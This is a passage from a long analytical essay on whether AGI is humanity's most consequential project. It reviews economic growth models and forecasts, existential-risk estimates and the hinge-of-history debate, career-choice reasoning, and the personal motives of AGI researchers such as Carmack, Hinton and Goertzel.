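5. At $15,000, that requires s to be about 20%, an ordinary rate for a Western country.

The calculation shows that the argument requires only software that matches an average worker and runs as efficiently as a brain, without superintelligence or any further fall in hardware prices. But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the hardware cost ten times as much, people would have to invest everything they produced, and estimates of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The model also assumes that digital workers can do every kind of work, including physical work.

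Their third argument is that automating a large share of work in a short period would cause a surge in output, even if the surge did not last. They then consider nine objections. They take regulation seriously, but think that using it to stop growth would probably require lasting coordination between countries, each with a strong incentive to defect. They find objections about scarce land or energy less convincing, because the people making them rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Tom Davidson's 2021 report, which they build on, gave a 30% probability of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both figures are personal judgements about how far to trust the models, rather than results the models produce.

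### How much can one bottleneck hold back?

If a project takes ten days and AI makes five of them instantaneous, the project still takes five days, so it is only twice as fast. In general, removing a share s of the time speeds up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). Removing 90% of the time makes it 10 times as fast and removing 99% makes it 100 times as fast, so going from 90% to 99% adds far more speed than the first 90% did.

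Jones calls the steps that remain "weak links". The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his version after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A related effect, named after William Baumol, explains why weak links come to dominate spending. When farming became more productive, food became cheap, farming shrank as a share of the economy, and spending shifted towards services that had improved less. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

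Jones and Tonetti apply this to the whole economy. If AI does tasks that now account for a share s of GDP with infinite productivity, total output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Every task is essential if σ is below 1. If σ is 1 or higher, no task is essential, and infinite productivity in any one task gives infinite output. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as the one for the ten-day project. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. The first two rows below are their examples, and the others apply the same formula.

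| Share of GDP that AI automates | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Free and unlimited software would therefore make the country only 1% or 2% richer. Even perfect automation of all cognitive work, which many people would call AGI, would add only 19% at their preferred value.

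There are two reasons to be careful with this calculation. Its result depends heavily on σ, and past data can't show what σ would be in an economy full of digital workers. It also holds the output of every other task fixed, but in practice the displaced lawyers and programmers could do some of the remaining work, and the AI could help design machines for the rest.

Jones and Tonetti simulate automation spreading through both production and research. If machines keep improving at the pace seen in American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They suggest such tasks might include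 comforting a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

The paper's historical estimates are also less certain than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same kinds of work. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

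Much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers is about these links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that output was just 4% higher by 2040 in an earlier version of the same paper, while AI company leaders expected large effects within years. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will come earlier than in even Jones's fastest scenario. Someone can therefore believe in weak links and still expect explosive growth, since the formula has growth taking off once the last links are automated but doesn't specify when that will happen.

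### Acemoglu's low estimate, and what has happened since

The best-known estimate of a small effect comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), he judged that most tasks exposed to AI either had low value or could not yet be automated reliably.

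Other economists used the same general method and got much larger numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and an OECD team estimated 0.25 to 0.6. The highest estimate is nearly 20 times Acemoglu's, mostly because the economists made different assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how many firms will pay to use it.

Acemoglu was forecasting the effects of near-term AI over about ten years, so it is too early to call him wrong about output. But his judgement about AI's reliability has already proved too pessimistic. Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the length of software task leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026 alone. An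 estimate based on what AI could do reliably in 2024 is now mainly a lower bound on what AI could do for the economy, and is of little use for predicting the effects of AGI. Even Aghion and Bunel expected the gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a different case for slow change. They argue that AI has to go through the same stages as electricity and the internet did, each at its own pace. They count both as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI's effects will be small.

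The first stage is invention, which produces new methods and capabilities. The second is innovation, which turns them into products. The third is diffusion, when people adopt the products and organisations change how they work. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* divide diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and a later period of adaptation. He also stresses the gap between models and products, because a firm can't tell from a test of a model whether the product will be useful.

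On this view, speeding up the first stage does little to speed up the last. If a lab releases models twice as often, hospitals won't necessarily rewrite their procedures twice as fast. Electricity followed this pattern. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electrification took about 50 years to transform factories and cities.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that the technology determines its own effects. They expect people to stay in charge and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. In a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that the social effects of a powerful technology are hard to predict from the technology alone. For instance, AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had expected did not happen.

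Employment has so far fitted their account fairly well. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, long an obvious target for automation. He also cites François Chollet's remark that AI can't yet fully do any job that existed in 2022, not even translation.

The account's weak point is that it leaves out superintelligent AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reading of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say their picture of future work does not apply to such AI, a concept they regard as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The omission matters because diffusion is slow largely due to the skilled work it requires, such as redesigning procedures, training staff, connecting old databases and satisfying regulators. A machine that could do most cognitive work could do much of this too, and a new firm staffed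 mostly by such machines would have no old procedures to rewrite. The speed at which electricity spread is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AGI would spread, though some delays would remain because voters, courts and patients would still move at their own pace.

Williams takes a position between the two sides. He is broadly sympathetic to doubts about speed and scale, but thinks none of the arguments for them is decisive. He thinks the best of these arguments show only that change will be slower and more uneven than believers in imminent superintelligence expect, not that those believers are wrong about its direction.

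### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for the American economy, which they reported in a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

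Respondents first gave their overall forecast, then forecast growth in three scenarios for AI's capabilities in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Overall, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
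|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecast of about 2.5% is higher than the usual official and private medium-term forecasts of around 2.0%. In the rapid scenario, which economists gave a 14% chance, experts expect growth of around 4%. They also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs.

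Weak links help explain why these forecasts are so low for a world in which machines beat people at most things. In the table of bottlenecks above, automating half the economy raises output by 35% when σ is 0.3. Spread over 20 years, that adds 1.5 points of growth a year, which on top of 2% gives the economists' 3.5%. Automating 90% over the same period would add about 5 points a year. The median economist's answer is therefore reasonable if machines that can do most tasks end up doing about half of them by value, but harder to defend if they end up doing nearly all of them.

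Economists were also unsure. In the rapid scenario, their median 10th-to-90th-percentile range for growth in 2045–49 was 1% to 7%, and some AI experts forecast growth above 10%. Karger and colleagues found that long-run disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. If that is right, better evidence about AI's abilities won't settle the disagreement.

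Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but the researchers could not adjust for whatever makes someone willing to spend a whole working day on forecasts about AI.

### What adoption and productivity data can show

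AI has spread faster than personal computers and the internet had at the same stage. The Richmond Fed reports that 55% of Americans said they were using AI in August 2025, and that the share of businesses using it rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that AI will spread slowly. However, such surveys may count anyone who has tried a chatbot as a user, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with how long organisations take to rebuild their work around a tool.

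Productivity is the better test, but the evidence is not clear yet. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6% a year since. Adding 0.7 percentage points a year, which is within Aghion and Bunel's range, would only return growth to its pre-2007 rate. An effect the size of Acemoglu's estimate would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth.

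Employment figures are just as hard to interpret. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it had little to do with whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

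Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that AI's lasting effects would probably take years to appear in output or productivity figures, as the effects of earlier technologies did. Some gains may never fully appear, since International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites research suggesting that national accounts can miss quality improvements and time savings. It also notes that most work on AI's effect on the whole economy still relies more on models than on measured output. The absence of a boom so far therefore fits both models of growth, though it does rule out the idea that fast progress in AI must show up in growth immediately.

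GDP would also miss some of what people care about most. Conversable Economist points out that if AI helped researchers give the average person several more decades of healthy life, that could matter more than any change in the growth rate. AI could also cause harm well before it speeds up growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay AI's benefits, because nearly all of them have to be fixed before growth takes off, but may bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker has to break only one. A system that is superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else would add little to GDP, but someone could still use it to hack the financial system.

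## Is it more consequential than every other project?

To show that AGI is the most consequential project, its supporters have to compare it with the alternatives, because a technology can change nearly everything people do and still matter less than another. Three measures cover most of what people seem to mean by "consequential": breadth (how much of life a project changes), permanence (how hard the change would be to undo), and whether the project helps or hinders the others. The entries below are rough judgements.

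| Project | Breadth | Permanence | Effect on other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nearly every industry | Lasting, though people could still change how they used it | Made most of them possible, including AI |
| Nuclear weapons | War and diplomacy | A large enough war could be irreversible | Mostly a danger to them |
| Engineered biology | Medicine, farming, some manufacturing | An engineered pandemic could be irreversible | Healthier people, or a disaster that stops everything |
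| Clean energy | Anything that uses power | Avoids warming that would last for centuries | Cheaper power for all of them, including AI |
| AGI | Any work that depends on thinking | Could settle who, or what, holds power | Could speed up all of them, including the dangerous ones |

AGI doesn't clearly beat other projects on either of the first two measures. Electricity reached nearly every industry, and extinction would be equally permanent whatever caused it. The case for AGI is that it might score highly on all three measures.

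Comparisons with the past also depend on whether older technologies are credited with everything that people later built on them. If they are, AGI can never outrank electricity, because nobody could train an AI model without it. The claim makes more sense as a comparison between projects that people could work on now.

### Could it solve or worsen everything else?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the most detailed case that AGI would transform the other projects. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the chips available for running them increase 2.5-fold and each chip's output increases tenfold. If those trends continued after AI's total research effort matched people's, research would speed up enormously.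 Even after allowing for slow experiments, they think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not.

They measure progress as an average across fields, so very fast progress in mathematics and computing could make up for none in medicine. A high average would then do little to help someone waiting for a cancer drug. In Jones's growth model, by contrast, the slowest essential step limits growth.

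AGI also wouldn't deserve full credit for discoveries it only sped up. If it produced a cure in 2040 that people would otherwise have found in 2060, its contribution would be making the cure available 20 years earlier. Such gains would still be enormous when added up over many fields, but much smaller than the full value of everything AGI helped to invent.

The same speed could make the rival projects more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster research to make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise needed to create a bioweapon. Robot-run factories could expand nuclear arsenals, and an effective missile defence could tempt its owner to strike first. But researchers could also use AI to develop protection, such as better detection of new pathogens. They calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would increase the energy supply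 a hundredfold. They also warn that fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun would heat the planet by tens of degrees, even if they emitted no greenhouse gases.

Human decisions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

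Some people who expect superintelligence think the only problem that matters is making it share human goals, because it will solve the rest if its builders succeed, and nothing else will help if they fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, because a new bioweapon might arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence does, and countries may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will end up with it. So even if AGI matters most, some other projects can't wait for it.

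### What if nearly all the value is in the far future?

A different argument for ranking AGI first depends on how many people might live after us. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

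Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this sounds like an argument for building advanced technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

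Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, showed that the argument doesn't need space travel. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. His calculation runs as follows:

1. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time.
2. With lives of about a century, that is 10^16 future lives.
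3. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-8.
4. Cutting the risk by that much is therefore worth 10^8 lives, or a hundred million.

Bostrom suggested, as a rule of thumb, maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He called this a guide to priorities, not an absolute principle.

The calculation also assumes that it is a loss when a possible person never exists. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, notes that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on ethical questions like this one. Bostrom's 2003 paper considers the alternative of counting only harm to people who exist or will exist anyway. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each person alive would lose perhaps 40 years of life to extinction. He puts that loss in the same broad range as the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease, which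 would make extinction a very important problem but not one that obviously outranks all others.

### Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics

Bostrom's argument applies to anything that could end humanity. It supports ranking AI above pandemics only if AI is more likely to end humanity or easier to make safe.

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. In a critical review, Fodor (2020) notes that about ten of those roughly 17 percentage points come from AI that its makers fail to align with human goals. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that he put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from natural ones at 1 in 10,000. His figures for nuclear war and climate change were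 about 1 in 1,000 each.

Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids by tracking them and counting past impacts. No such record exists for AI or engineered pandemics, so Ord had to rely on judgement. For AI, he started from what he took to be the expert view, a roughly 1 in 2 chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within a century. His estimate for AI of 1 in 10 then implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive.

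Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him saying their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". His figures for AI and engineered pandemics differ by only a factor of three, so by his own standard we can't use them to say with any confidence which risk is larger.

Other forecasters disagree by much more than that. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, a difference of more than 160 times. The sceptics' estimate shows how much Ord's ranking depends on whom one asks, but it doesn't reverse the ranking, because they might also think pandemics are less dangerous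 than he does.

### Is this the most important century?

Karnofsky argues in his series that AI could make this the most important century humanity will ever have. He sent a short version to the economist Tyler Cowen, who published it on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). In it, Karnofsky argued that several lines of evidence, including expert surveys and estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain, point to transformative AI this century. He thought there were almost no arguments for a date after 2100.

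On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky conceded that the "most important century" claim lacked the kind of robust expert consensus that supports action on climate change. The arrival of transformative AI also wouldn't be enough to make the claim true. If later centuries bring several more revolutions of the same size, this century could be hugely important without being the most important.

William MacAskill had already argued against such claims. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures a person's influence by how much good they can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now instead of investing it. He then asks how likely it is that people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live:

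1. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people to come.
2. Before looking at any evidence, we should reason as if we were a random draw from everyone who ever lives.
3. The starting probability is then a million divided by a trillion trillion, or 1 in 10^18. With only a hundred trillion people, it is still 1 in 100 million.
4. To raise 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, we would need evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

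A well-run clinical trial with a statistically significant result might raise the odds of a hypothesis by a factor of about three. MacAskill thought informal arguments about future technology deserved little more weight than that, and that someone who seems to be living at history's turning point is more likely to be mistaken than right. People have claimed to live at such a turning point before. Li Si, an adviser to the rulers of Qin in ancient China, urged one of them to seize "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

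He also argued that people's influence has grown as they have learned more. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to do good would have believed in werewolves and accepted slavery, and would have done better to leave his money to us. If the trend continues, we should leave our money to our successors. At a 5% real return, that money would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition of the problem assumed humanity would survive. People who call this the hinge of history usually do so because they think humanity might not survive. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the starting probability is at least 0.1 × (1 million ÷ 7.7 billion), or about 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times higher than 1 in 10^18. Raising it to 1 in 10 would still take evidence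 with a Bayes factor of about 8,500, so the reply makes the hinge claim much less absurd but does not make it likely.

Mogensen also found the argument from growing influence unclear. It depends on separating spending from investment, but for someone who mainly cares about the far future, nearly everything worth doing looks like an investment.

MacAskill granted from the start that the present is unusual. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 of today's economies for every atom in the galaxy, so rapid growth can't last. People are also most likely to discover a decisive technology during a period of rapid growth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about his later work on AI, he said he had moved away from his old view. By his informal tally, people who reasoned from the details of a technology had predicted COVID-19, solar power and AI better than people who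 relied on long-run trends. He added that superforecasters did not share many of his new views.

His original objection is much weaker against the claim that AGI outranks other current projects. The probability of 1 in 10^18 comes from comparing ourselves with everyone who will ever live. If there are 20 serious candidates for the most consequential project of the next few decades, each starts with a 1 in 20 chance, and ordinary evidence can change that probability a lot. AGI could be the most consequential of the 20 even if a project in the year 2500 matters more.

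### Does a high risk make safety work more valuable?

Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that when the value at stake is a long future, reducing a danger can be worth less the greater the danger is, which is the opposite of what people usually assume.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and in every later one. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. If people removed all of this century's risk and left later centuries unchanged, the average would rise to five. With a risk of 1% per century, doing the same would raise it from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because a higher risk in later centuries shortens the future that people save. But at 20%, people would have to remove 20 times as much risk to gain that century.

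The calculation changes if the risk is high now and then falls to almost nothing. With a risk of 20% this century and one in a million per century afterwards, removing this century's risk would add about 200,000 centuries. People who think reducing the risk has astronomical value therefore have to assume the "time of perils" hypothesis, that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is poorly supported.

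The period could end if people build a superintelligence that shares their goals and prevents later disasters. But then the astronomical value of making AI safe depends partly on whether AI can make everything else safe, which is one of the claims in dispute. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but MacAskill notes that it would do little against a hostile superintelligence.

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that correcting three common errors makes the value of reducing existential risk far lower than the leading estimates. These are good reasons not to multiply a tiny probability by 10^16 lives and treat the result as decisive. But the risk is still important, because even the sceptics' 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone amounts to about ten million expected deaths among people alive today.

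### Should people build it?

Developing nuclear weapons was one of the most consequential projects of the twentieth century, but few people take that as a reason to build more of them. Likewise, the importance of AGI is a reason to decide carefully whether to build it, but doesn't settle whether we should.

Bostrom's argument is a reason to accept long delays for a small gain in safety, but not to abandon advanced technology for good. In his 2013 paper, he counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops such technology, as an existential catastrophe. Speed matters more if we count only people who will exist whatever we do, since many people alive now would die if the technology came too late to save them.

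Some people who think AGI is the most consequential project also dislike how companies are building it. One is Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that companies and countries are developing the technology at "breakneck speed" while commercial and geopolitical rivalry overshadows the risk to the species. He calls this "not an ideal situation". MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he would slow the intelligence explosion, and that economic growth of about 10% a year seemed good to him.

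### Should one more person work on it?

A career choice depends on what one more person would change. A rough estimate of this is the project's importance multiplied by how much that person would raise its chance of success. Suppose success at making AGI safe is worth 100 units and success at a less important project is worth 20. Suppose also that the difference one person makes is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on the problem.

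| | Making AGI safe | Less important project |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | 100 | 20 |
| People already working on it | 10,000 | 100 |
| Extra chance of success from one more person | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Expected value added by that person | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The less important project is the better choice by a factor of 20, because it is a fifth as important but has a hundredth of the staff. These numbers are all invented, and different ones could reverse the result. AGI safety would be the better choice if fewer than 500 people were working on it, or for someone who could contribute 30 times as much to it as to the other project. The right choice for a programmer such as John Carmack, who weighed AGI against nuclear fission, may therefore not be right for a biologist.

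Neglect was once a strong argument for working on AI safety. Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks, according to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). The argument gets weaker as more people act on it, and it never applied equally to every job in AI. An engineer who joins a leading lab to make its models more capable may mainly bring the next model forward by a few days. If that leaves less time for safety work, the engineer could lower the chance of success, and the enormous importance of AGI would make that harm greater.

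MacAskill's choice of work is an example of this reasoning within AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he looks for neglected problems roughly as important as an AI takeover, and that he chose work where a background in philosophy is useful.

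## Why did some researchers find it the most inspiring project to work on?

Few of the people who chose to work on AGI before 2020 describe making a calculation like MacAskill's, though one might persuade someone that they ought to work on it. Instead, they talk about wanting a tool that could solve other problems, curiosity, a childhood ambition, or fear of who else might build it. Most had several of these motives at once. A private email from the time is better evidence of their motives than a speech to possible recruits or a recollection fifty years later.

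### Solve intelligence first

Hassabis's motto, solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, is the clearest example of leverage as a motive, because it treats solving one problem as the way to solve many others. He has often said in interviews that he was first drawn to the big questions of physics and chose AI as a tool for answering them. The motto was also DeepMind's public mission, so it was partly advertising and helped attract staff and investors.

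AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known scientific success, gives the motto mixed support. The system, which earned Hassabis a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. But AlphaFold is a narrow system, so DeepMind made this advance without completing the motto's first step, solving intelligence.

John Carmack, who programmed the video games Doom and Quake, gave a more personal version in November 2019. In a note that Willison (2019) reproduced, he wrote that he wanted to try a problem "where the solution really isn't in sight" before he got too old. He thought AGI was possible and "enormously valuable", and that he had a "non-negligible chance of making a difference". He called this "a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic", after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so huge that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing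 over your wallet. Philosophers usually use it as a warning against this kind of reasoning. Carmack's case is less absurd than the mugging because he didn't think his chance was tiny, though he gave no number.

Carmack explained the choice more fully in an August 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. After years of working on virtual reality, he had narrowed his options to AGI and cheap nuclear fission. He still thought fission was a very good bet. Refined uranium accounts for only a couple of percent of the cost of electricity, so a reactor that needed five times as much fuel could still be worth building if the rest of the plant were much cheaper. But the project would involve a fairly large team and a lot of politics, and he enjoyed neither.

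AGI seemed to suit Carmack better. He guessed that the program would take tens of thousands of lines of code, few enough for one person to write, and that fewer than six key insights were missing, each simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope. He therefore thought this might be the "highest leverage moment for potentially a single individual" in history. He gave a 55–60% chance that AGI would show "signs of life" by 2030, meaning a system that could learn in a recognisably human way, at about the level of a toddler with a learning disability. Engineers could then work out how to educate it. He wanted it to become a "universal remote worker" that could do any job people do through a computer.

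Carmack's reasoning is mostly about which project suited him. He said somebody should be working on fission too. His claim about leverage is weaker, because it depends on the missing pieces being small. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from companies with thousands of employees and enormous numbers of chips, which is evidence that one person couldn't build a whole system alone. One person might still find an important insight, though Carmack himself expected that using it would take large numbers of chips. He also had a company to promote. In the same month as the podcast, he announced $20 million of investment in his AGI start-up, Keen Technologies.

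By 2025, some researchers were citing leverage as a reason to influence AGI rather than to invent it. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) told young scientists that they had an "immense amount of leverage" over how AI would transform the world, since small changes early in an exponential process can lead to very different outcomes. He was far more confident about what AI could do than about how people would use it. His employer, Anthropic, recruits people like those in his audience, so it stood to benefit if they believed him. But his argument doesn't favour the labs in particular, since the work he thought important included laws against targeted manipulation and software to protect people from a dangerous web.

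### Curiosity about minds

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, admitted that curiosity drove his work. According to Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Hinton said he expected governments to use advanced AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was still doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who had said that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

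At the time, Hinton thought such AI was many decades away, a view he gave up in 2023. He did not claim in his answer that the work would do good. Someone can find a project irresistible and also expect it to end badly, so the fact that AGI inspires people is not evidence that it would be beneficial.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), studied psychology before he turned to computing. He has long presented AI as an attempt to understand minds, and thinks that understanding intelligence well enough to create it would be one of the great achievements of science. A researcher with this motive cares more about explaining intelligence than about making a useful product. AGI built by methods that nobody understood would not provide that explanation.

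Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, was both curious and worried about AGI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, he said that he found fear debilitating and preferred to "build things out of love rather than fear". He thought many people should eventually control AGI, rather than a few. When Fridman asked how to achieve that, Zaremba said that he found such questions extremely hard and mostly relied on Altman, whom he trusted as a friend. It is understandable for a scientist to divide up the work this way, but it makes the project's safety depend on one person's character.

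### Ambitions formed early

Ben Goertzel, who edited the book that gave AGI its name, traces his interest to early childhood. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ben Goertzel*, 2020), he recalled that when he was about three, he watched a Star Trek episode in which the heroes disable a robot by telling it a logical paradox. He complained to his father that this made no sense, since people can cope with paradoxes.

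Around 1973, Ben Goertzel found Gerald Feinberg's *The Prometheus Project* in the public library in Haddonfield, New Jersey. Feinberg, a physicist, predicted that within a few decades people would have machines smarter than themselves, tiny machines that could build things out of molecules, and a cure for ageing. He thought people could use these inventions to expand human consciousness or to consume more, and he wanted the United Nations to educate the world about the choice and then hold a vote. Goertzel had already met such ideas in science fiction, but he said in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* that it was different to see a scientist argue for them in non-fiction.

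At about 12, he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds, logic and self-reference, and learned that people at universities were already trying to build thinking machines. He was also interested in immortality and time travel, but those seemed to need exotic physics or permission to experiment on people, whereas AI was "just programming". Four decades later, Carmack gave almost the same reason for choosing AGI over fission. AI attracted them both partly because a person could start working on it with just a computer.

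Goertzel's reasons changed as he got older. As a child, he wanted to know whether a machine could really think, and to create something better than the "fundamentally defective humans" around him. After he had children and saw his parents begin to age, he also wanted AGI to prevent suffering and death. By 2020, he was calling AGI "by far the most important thing" on the horizon. He thought a pill that greatly extended life would matter more than a colony on Mars, but that AGI would matter more than either, because a benevolent AGI would solve all the other problems. This is the same leverage argument as Hassabis's, but Goertzel specified that the AGI had to be benevolent and said there could be other kinds.

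These memories are probably right in outline but unreliable in detail. Goertzel said in 2020 that he found Feinberg's book in the mid-1970s, and in 2025 that it was probably 1973. He also remembers Feinberg as a Princeton physicist, although Feinberg taught at Columbia. A larger problem is that many children watched Star Trek, and interviewers don't ask the ones who went into unrelated fields how it shaped their careers.

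Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work on neural networks helped make modern speech recognition possible, has said for many years that his goal since about the age of 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. His 1987 thesis, on programs that learn how to learn, gives this some independent support, because he wrote it well before he had any commercial reason to claim such a goal. Shane Legg came to the idea in his twenties. He has credited Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) with convincing him that AI would become enormously more important within his lifetime, and he worked for a start-up of Goertzel's before writing a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence.

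Researchers who took up AGI this early had to accept that many colleagues would think them cranks. Goertzel called doing so "career suicide". Their persistence is good evidence that they were sincere, though they could still have been mistaken.

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

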